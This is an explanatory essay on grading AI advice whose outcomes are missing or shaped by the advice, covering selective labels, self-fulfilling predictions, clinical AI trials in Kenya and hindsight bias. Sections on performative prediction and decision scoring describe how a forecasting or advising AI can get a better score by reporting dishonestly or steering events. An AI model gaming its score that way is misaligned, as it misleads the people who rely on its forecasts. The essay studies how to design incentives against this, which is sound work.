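In the surgery example, both options leave a result to record, but often only one does. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them, and judges try to release people who will come back. Machine-learning researchers call these outcomes labels. Medicine has a version of the problem called verification bias, in which a hospital learns for certain who has a disease only among the patients it sends for the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work from 1983.

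In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could look up whether a borrower repaid if its loan officers had approved an application that the AI system would have refused. But if the officers had refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan to check. The company could therefore tell whether the system was right to be stricter than the officers, but not whether it was right to be more generous.

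A grader can still put limits on the system's default rate. Suppose the system would lend to 600 applicants. The officers lent to 450 of them, and 45 of those defaulted. The other 150 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the system's default rate lies between 45/600 and 195/600, or 7.5% and 32.5%. Narrowing that range requires more data or an assumption. The officers may have refused the 150 because of something that wasn't in their files, such as an evasive answer in an interview, so the grader can't safely assume that they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar files.

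Weighting doesn't solve this problem either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the first requirement, that each option has some chance of being chosen, rarely holds in such settings. For example, if every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the known outcomes will include none for such defendants.

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses disagreement between human decision-makers. Suppose that cases reach judges more or less at random, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and that a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss their court date. The grader takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The court knows whether the remaining 80 appeared, so the grader doesn't have to guess what a jailed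 defendant would have done. If ten of them missed court, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. But the comparison assumes that the algorithm would also have jailed the ten people the lenient judge jailed, and it can't test an algorithm that would release more than 90.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers took unusual care over the missing outcomes, but these large gains are still simulated. They also note that judges may care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular.

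Ignoring the missing outcomes can reinforce a model's errors as well as make its grade less accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case that amounts to a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature, and it is so simple that raising its estimate for them lowers its estimate for everyone else. When the lender retrains it on the repayments it can see, the model becomes as confident as its settings allow that the feature predicts repayment, and so rates the other 90% as bad risks. Those applicants never get loans, so the lender never sees that they would repay. The paper suggests training against the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants instead of leaving them out, which limits the error but requires some idea of what is plausible.

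### People who don't do as they are told

Everyone in the surgery example followed the advice. In practice people choose whether to follow advice, and their reasons for choosing also affect how they fare. Suppose an AI system recommends a useless diet to 1,000 users. Half of them look after themselves and have a 5% chance of falling ill this year, while the other half have a 15% chance. If 80% of the careful users and 20% of the rest adopt the diet, 7% of the dieters and 13% of the non-dieters will fall ill. A grader who compared dieters with non-dieters would wrongly conclude that the diet nearly halves illness.

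The grader can avoid this by randomizing who receives the advice and then comparing everyone who received it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Suppose that 60% of patients who are advised to have an operation have it and 80% survive, while 20% of patients who receive no advice have it and 76% survive. The advice raised survival by four percentage points. If it worked only by changing who had the operation, and dissuaded nobody from having it, the whole gain came from the 40% of patients it persuaded. The operation therefore raised their survival by 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points on average.

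The four-point figure describes the system as people actually use it, and would fall if the system's explanations became less convincing. The ten-point figure describes the operation, but only for people whom the advice could persuade. Neither figure shows what would happen if the system made every decision itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) shows how to compare people deciding alone with people who have AI recommendations when access to the recommendations is randomized, and applies the method to a trial of risk scores in pretrial cases. D'Amour explains that such data can give only a range of possible results for the AI system acting alone, because the system would make some decisions that no human in the trial made.

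### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can work as advice even if it recommends nothing. A warning that a patient is likely to have a heart attack leads a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the heart attack may then not happen. The warning was useful, but a grader who checks only whether the event occurred will count this self-defeating forecast, one that helps prevent what it predicts, as a false alarm. The same grader will give credit to a self-fulfilling forecast for predicting an event that it helped cause.

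van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example. A hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts who will be alive in six months and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die sooner than they would have, and the model's predictions look better than ever.

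The table gives illustrative numbers for this case and for a heart drug that works, assuming half of the patients are in each risk group. The last column shows the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

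| Model and period | Who gets treatment | High-risk group | Low-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, before | Everyone | 40% survive | 60% survive | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy, after | Low-risk patients only | 20% survive | 60% survive | 0.71 |
| Heart drug, before | Nobody | 40% have an attack | 10% have an attack | 0.70 |
| Heart drug, after | High-risk patients only | 15% have an attack | 10% have an attack | 0.56 |

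The radiotherapy model reduced overall survival from 50% to 40%, and its AUC rose. The heart model halved the rate of heart attacks, and its AUC fell. A hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the heart model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of earlier treatment policy, kind of outcome and change in AUC. Four are harmful, and AUC rises in two of those.

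Calibration does reveal the change, since the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients whose outcome didn't depend on it. A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for deciding on treatment, though they conclude that it is useless for this. If radiotherapy had made no difference to survival for the patients who lost it, the model would have stayed calibrated while sparing them the side effects, which was the hospital's aim.

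### The bank run that scores best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens when a forecaster knows that the forecast will influence the event. In their example, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run then becomes

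chance of a run = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is honest here if it equals the probability of the event once the forecast has been given. Three forecasts meet this condition, and mathematicians call them fixed points. The expected Brier scores below follow from the formula.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
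| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An honest forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe and an honest one that nearly guarantees its ruin get the same Brier score. A dishonest forecast that a run is certain scores best. It frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

The bank example illustrates a general problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best strategy when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule can reward a dishonest forecast when forecasts do affect outcomes. For events with two outcomes, they can design rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but such a rule might pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two-thirds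 and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that closeness. In their simulations of 948 simple worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

The training method matters as much as the scoring formula. Training that favours the best-scoring forecasts will favour those that make events predictable. The developer can instead collect the outcomes that followed the last round of forecasts, fit the next round to them as if they were fixed, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process ends at an honest forecast. In the bank example, a system that starts by forecasting more than 60% will climb to 90%, and one that starts lower will settle at 10%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank's survival depends on the initial one.

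### Paying for honest advice

Advice creates another incentive to misreport, because it determines which forecast anyone can check. Suppose an AI system believes that a patient has a 60% chance of surviving with surgery and a 10% chance without it. The doctor always picks the option with the higher stated chance, and the system gets a Brier score, where lower is better, for that option alone. If the system reports honestly, the patient has surgery and the expected score is 0.24. If it claims that surgery offers only a 5% chance, the patient doesn't have it, so nobody can test the false claim. The expected score then improves to 0.09, because a likely death is easier to predict than an uncertain recovery.

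In 2010 Othman and Sandholm showed that this problem is general. If the decision-maker chooses without any randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the only best strategy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and pays nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert falsely says that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

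The remedy is a decision scoring rule, which takes account of how the decision-maker chose as well as how accurate the forecast was. The simplest version is

payment = ordinary score for the chosen option / probability of choosing that option

This is inverse probability weighting again. Suppose the company picks the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The honest expert can now expect 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (2/9)/0.1 = 2/9. On average, the liar still gains 2/9 for solar but loses 0.32 for the false forecast about wind, for a total of about −0.10. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare every topic equally if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to questions the assistant was less likely to mark.

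The company can pick the best-looking option with a probability as close to 100% as it likes, as long as every option has some chance of being picked. But if the other option has a 1% chance, its score is multiplied by 100 when it is picked. Honesty is still the best strategy on average, but each adviser's total score depends heavily on a few random draws.

Chen and colleagues describe a method that doesn't rely on chance. The company asks a single expert which option to take and pays the expert a share of the profit. The expert then shares the company's goal, so the company can follow the recommendation. But it gives up honest forecasts for the options it rejects, and it can't pool the knowledge of several experts. The method also depends on rewarding the right outcome. A system rewarded only for patients' survival would recommend surgery to all 200 patients in the earlier example, however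 much the operations harmed them. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other solutions, including scoring two forecasters against each other so that one's gain is the other's loss. Steering the decision towards a predictable option then gains a forecaster nothing, because it makes the forecast easier for both.

### What the lottery costs

Choosing at random means sometimes doing what the adviser believes is worse. In the surgery example, ten severe patients waited because of a random draw, and on average two more of them died than if all ten had had surgery. A company can write off a bad wind farm, but random choice is harder to justify in a hospital, which would have to explain to a patient's family that software had chosen the treatment at random.

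Even a very small lottery can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the system sends 99% of severe patients to surgery and tells 1% to wait. After 10,000 patients, 100 have waited, and about 20 more have died than if everyone had had surgery. That is enough to show clearly that surgery is better. A trial that split 200 severe patients evenly would lead to about the same number of extra deaths and give almost as precise an answer. It would finish thousands of patients sooner, and everyone after that could have surgery. A permanent small lottery makes more sense when the system or its patients keep changing, because last year's answer may no longer hold.

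Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better, since no patient gives up a known benefit. A hospital could draw lots only when the system rates two options as nearly equal and the patient agrees. But it would learn nothing about the cases in which the system is confident and wrong. The heart drugs in CAST, for example, seemed likely to help until researchers compared them with a randomly assigned placebo.

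Randomising who sees the advice is often more acceptable than randomising what happens to the patient. D'Amour points out that it leaves a human expert in charge of every decision, so a doctor who sees that a patient urgently needs surgery can still operate. Courts that assign cases to judges almost at random already provide some of this variation. Neither approach provides evidence about options that no human would choose. If no doctor would ever send a certain kind of patient home, for example, neither will show whether an AI system is right to recommend it, and somebody has to decide whether finding out is worth deliberately putting a patient at risk.

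## Trials that judge AI advice by later results

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Several research groups have randomised access to AI advice and then measured later outcomes. The most complete example is a trial of AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its electronic patient records. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning the officer can choose to open, and red interrupts the officer's work until they acknowledge it. The officer may keep the original decision even after a red alert.

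Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. They found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits in the AI group and 35% in the other group, a relative reduction of 16%. They found treatment errors in about 50% and 57% of visits, respectively, a relative reduction of 13%.

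The physicians did not know how the patients had fared, so a bad outcome could not influence their judgment. But two physicians reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters make mistakes equally often in both groups, those mistakes are more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

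A more serious worry is that the raters were grading the written record rather than the care itself. AI Consult prompts officers to fill in missing details, and the largest improvement, 32%, was in the patient's history and examination. An officer who had always asked about allergies, and now also wrote down the answer, would appear to be giving better care. Hiding from the raters which officers had the tool doesn't solve this problem, because the tool changes the record they read.

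The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda's managers then coached officers, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with a red alert unresolved, compared with about 40% in the group where the software ran without showing its alerts. The 13% reduction therefore reflects both the software and the management campaign, and a clinic that only installed the software might not see the same reduction.

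Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and about 60% of the patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which was another reason for an independent trial that followed patients.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

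*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two family physicians judged each reported event.

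Physicians again rated the AI group's records higher. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. But treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) compared with 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers got an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer of them with the tool. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect on treatment failure.

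The most likely reason is that the two groups of officers saw patients at a different mix of clinics. The researchers randomised officers, and with only about six per clinic, some clinics ended up by chance with far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of what the officer does, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is, just as the combined figures in the earlier surgery example made the operation look worse because its patients were more ill.

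The trial's statistical model reduces this distortion by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate, so a single officer with many patients and many failures has less influence on the result.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but these estimates are not independent. With about 12 failures per clinic, a model of the kind they used pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one, so most would favour AI even if a few clinics had seen no benefit.

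### How many patients a rare failure takes

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of patients needed is approximately

patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives 7.84 × 0.034375 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients in each arm.

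That figure applies to independent patients, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, like forecast questions that share a cause. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which means enrolling 50% more people. The last row of the table uses the combined rate of hospitalisation and death in the trial's control group, about 0.36%, and the same assumption that the tool prevents a quarter of these events.

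| Fall to detect | Patients per arm | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.36% to 0.27% | 61,000 | 91,000 |

The number of failures matters more than the number of patients. In both of the lower rows, the two arms together would produce about 380 events before the allowance for clustering, whereas the trial recorded 196. Only 31 patients went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without, which is far too few to establish that the tool is safe or that it saves lives. The team considered extending the trial to study these events but decided against it after learning that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

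If the 2025 study was right about the errors, the tool was unlikely to halve treatment failures. Even if every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of errors of every kind, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.75%, and a trial would need roughly 46,000 patients per arm to detect the change. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so most patients recover despite an error. If an error only doubles the risk of failure, cutting errors from 57% to 50% of visits would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.91%. Detecting that would take about 370,000 patients per arm.

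Records can therefore improve while outcomes stay the same. The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt the adjusted estimate that the tool prevented 23% of failures. It could have prevented that many if it mostly caught the dangerous mistakes, but luck may also have inflated the estimate.

### What the fourteen days left out

Some of a clinic's most valuable work has no visible effect within two weeks. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks over many years, but a patient who starts tablets today will probably feel no different on day 14, except perhaps for side effects. An officer who notices the condition therefore gets no credit for it in the trial's main outcome.

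The hypertension results reported by Agweyu and colleagues do not suggest that AI Consult was preventing strokes that a longer trial would have detected. Hypertension was newly diagnosed in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group. Of the newly diagnosed patients, 23 in the AI group and 36 in the control group started treatment. Chance could explain both differences. If the officers with AI had treated many more people for hypertension, a grader could have used treatment as a surrogate outcome and estimated the later benefit from earlier trials of blood pressure drugs.

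Short follow-up also makes needless treatment hard to detect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. A child with a viral fever usually recovers with or without antibiotics, so needless antibiotics go unnoticed.

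The trial also compared costs. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group after adjustment, while running the model cost about $0.04. But among patients with a high fever, officers in the two groups prescribed antibiotics about equally often (76% with AI and 79% without), so the saving may have come from cheaper drugs. Where the trial checked specific actions, such as prescribing an antibiotic or starting treatment for hypertension, it found no clear improvement. That makes it more plausible that some of the improvement in the rated records didn't carry over into patients' care, though the checks involved too few patients to settle the matter.

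The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 28% of cases. If the physicians were right, the advice was much better than the officers' use of it, and a trial that only compares outcomes between the two groups can't separate the quality of the advice from how officers used it.

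### The same advice in different hands

People's choices about which advice to follow mattered even more in an experiment with small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports the final results. The team recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. In 2023 they randomly chose 322 of the owners to receive an AI assistant on WhatsApp, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the team then tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

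On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. In the final version's appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values, corrected for testing several effects, of 0.02 for the weaker businesses, 0.09 for the stronger ones, and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups.

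Otis and colleagues found no evidence in the messages that the stronger owners did better because they asked better questions or got better answers. Owners of strong and weak businesses asked about similar topics, such as finding customers and keeping chickens healthy, and received similar suggestions, about two dozen per owner on average. A model trained to predict from the assistant's answers whether an owner had a strong or a weak business did no better than guessing.

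Among the weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A price cut lowers revenue if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. Owners of stronger businesses tended to pick ideas that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

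This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. The researchers randomised access to the assistant, so they can be fairly confident that access caused the losses, but they didn't randomise which suggestions people followed. In their first working paper, from February 2024, they attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. They dropped that explanation after analysing the messages further, although the results for revenue and profit barely changed.

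If the later explanation is right, no single grade for the assistant holds for everyone. If we take the two estimates at face value and count each business equally, a group with equal numbers of weak and strong businesses would gain 0.5 × 15% − 0.5 × 10% = 2.5% on average. The average gain would fall to zero if 60% of the businesses were weak, and become a 5% loss if 80% were. Two banks with different customers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same software and both be right about their own customers.

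The weaker owners' bad choices were partly the adviser's failure. If an adviser lists five ideas and two would harm the person asking, that person still has to work out which ones to avoid, which is the hardest part and the one they needed help with. A developer who wants to improve the assistant needs to know how each suggestion affects the people likely to follow it.

Existing records can't show whether the advice to cut prices was bad, because owners who followed it may already have been losing customers. The developer could have the assistant leave out the suggestion in a random half of the cases where it would normally appear, then compare later results between the two halves. This trial would grade one piece of advice, including its effect on people who misuse it. It would need a large sample because most owners would ignore the suggestion.

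### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice whose results can't be measured in profit. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

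Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. People followed advice that seemed to have serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. But discussing a problem had no detectable benefit for well-being compared with discussing hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and by the follow-up the difference had gone.

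Comparing people only within the advice group would have made the advice look better. Those who said they had followed it improved more than those who said they hadn't. A company could publish that gap as proof that its advice works, but the gap was at least as large among people who had talked about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better for other reasons, as with the careful dieters in the earlier example. The study also relied on self-reports, so people who wanted to please the researchers may have exaggerated both how closely they followed suggestions and how much they improved.

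The study's title says that the advice doesn't improve well-being, which goes a little further than the evidence. The control group also had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation at all. The researchers also used a very broad outcome, a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, loneliness and similar matters. Advice to ask for a pay rise might succeed without changing that score, and advice to retrain as a nurse would take years to show results. A useful grade for such advice would need an outcome that fits the problem, such as whether the person got the pay rise.

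The researchers also varied whether the model knew personal details about the user. When it did, 77.7% of people reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalisation over a longer series of conversations, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot expressed less willingness to take its advice than those with an ordinary one. In every group, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over time. The study didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved, so the rising ratings might reflect good advice or just familiarity.

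### The answer, the tool and access to it

A grader can ask whether a particular answer was right, what the tool achieves when people use it as intended, or what happens when people get access and do as they like. Randomly assigning access tests the last of these directly. The table compares the four studies that tracked what people did afterward or how they fared.

| Study | Lag | Main outcome | Uptake | What the result grades |
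|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | None for the ratings; 8 days for the calls | Physicians' ratings of records | Red alerts left unresolved in about 20% of visits, against 40% without the tool | Access plus coaching, as seen in the records |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 14 days | Treatment failure | Of the red alerts reviewed, officers followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly | Access for officers |
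| Otis and colleagues | About two and a half months | Revenue and profit | 275 of 322 owners used the assistant | Access for owners, compared with a business guide |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | Well-being | 75.6% said they followed the advice | A talk about a problem, compared with one about hobbies |

None of the four trials grades individual answers by their outcomes. The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts comes closest, but it relied on expert judgment. For someone deciding whether to buy a tool, the effect of access is usually the right thing to measure, because a clinic can't control which advice its officers follow. A developer learns less from it, because finding no effect could mean that the advice was poor, that people ignored it, or that it helped some of them and harmed others.

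The earlier surgery example divided the effect of access by the share of people whom it persuaded. That calculation works when advice affects the outcome only through one clear action, such as having an operation, but it doesn't solve the developer's problem. A business owner who receives two dozen suggestions may follow three, adapt a fourth and get a fifth idea from thinking about the question. An officer who has seen many red alerts may also learn to avoid triggering them. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so the tool was probably influencing officers even in visits where it gave no red alert.

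The grades also arrive late. The business experiment tested a 2023 model, and the results of the Nairobi trial appeared about a year after its last patient enrolled, by which time developers had released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to do better. Even with a better model, officers may still fully follow only one red alert in five, and most patients may still recover anyway. The trial's failure rate of about 2% will still help whoever tests the next version work out how many patients to enrol.

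## Expert review of past medical, legal and strategic advice

The trials in Kenya and Britain measured how access to AI advice affects a group of people, but they can't show whether the advice in one patient's case was sound. Hospitals, courts and governments rely on experts to judge individual decisions by reading the file afterwards. An expert review needs no control group and can cover a decision made only once. Its main weakness is that the expert usually knows the outcome.

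### Grading one decision

A careful reviewer first establishes when the decision was made and what the adviser knew, or should have found out, by then. The reviewer then lists the available options, estimates how likely each was to go well or badly, weighs the stakes, and asks whether a competent adviser could have recommended the same thing.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man who has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. If the 70 applies only to people who survive the operation, surgery gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. A patient who dreads an early death might still refuse, but the physician's decision is reasonable. It is just as reasonable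 if the man dies during the operation, because the physician had taken the 8% risk into account.

### What knowing the result does to a reviewer

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a result to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

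| Outcome of the war | Probability from students who read only the passage | Probability from students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, the students who had read of an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If a reviewer were equally affected, and would have put the risk of death from the bypass at 8% without knowing the result, they would put it at about 15% after learning that the patient died.

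The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. One fact was that British officers had learned caution after some sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen, so telling a reviewer to ignore the outcome is not a dependable remedy.

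FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications of this work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much hindsight will bias a particular reviewer's judgment.

A reviewer who knows the exact odds can still judge a decision by its result, which is called outcome bias. To separate this from hindsight bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave a physician's decision to operate on a man with chest pain an average of 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The gap was largest, at about 1.2 points, when a doctor had chosen between two equally good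 tests. It disappeared when a doctor had ordered a test that should not have affected the treatment.

Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment probably understates the bias. It also had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, most of whom saw only one version of each case, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

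### Hiding the result from the reviewer

Knowing the outcome also affects professional reviewers' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw one version of each case. The share of ratings that judged the care "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

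Some of this shift might have been an honest inference, because an anaesthetist who reads about permanent brain damage may suspect a mistake that the record leaves out. But Caplan and colleagues had invented the injury in half of the versions, so in those versions it could not have been evidence of a mistake. If real reviewers react the same way, a doctor's grade depends heavily on how badly the patient was hurt.

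The obvious remedy is outcome-blinded review, in which the reviewer doesn't learn the result. A commentary on PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, recommends it for classifying diagnostic mistakes, along with an independent panel and a structured review of the process of care. The commentary notes that radiologists read the same chest X-ray differently when they know what happened to the patient. The physicians who rated the AI Consult records in Nairobi did not know the outcomes.

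Blinding reviewers to the outcome discards some evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can reveal what the decision-maker knew or did when the record is incomplete. Suppose 8% of a careful surgeon's patients die and 16% of a careless surgeon's do, and the file doesn't show which kind of surgeon operated. If both were equally likely beforehand, one death raises the probability that the surgeon was careless from 50% to 67%. If the file shows exactly what the surgeon did, the death adds no further evidence. Results matter more when the adviser has a reason to hide mistakes, because the adviser often writes the file.

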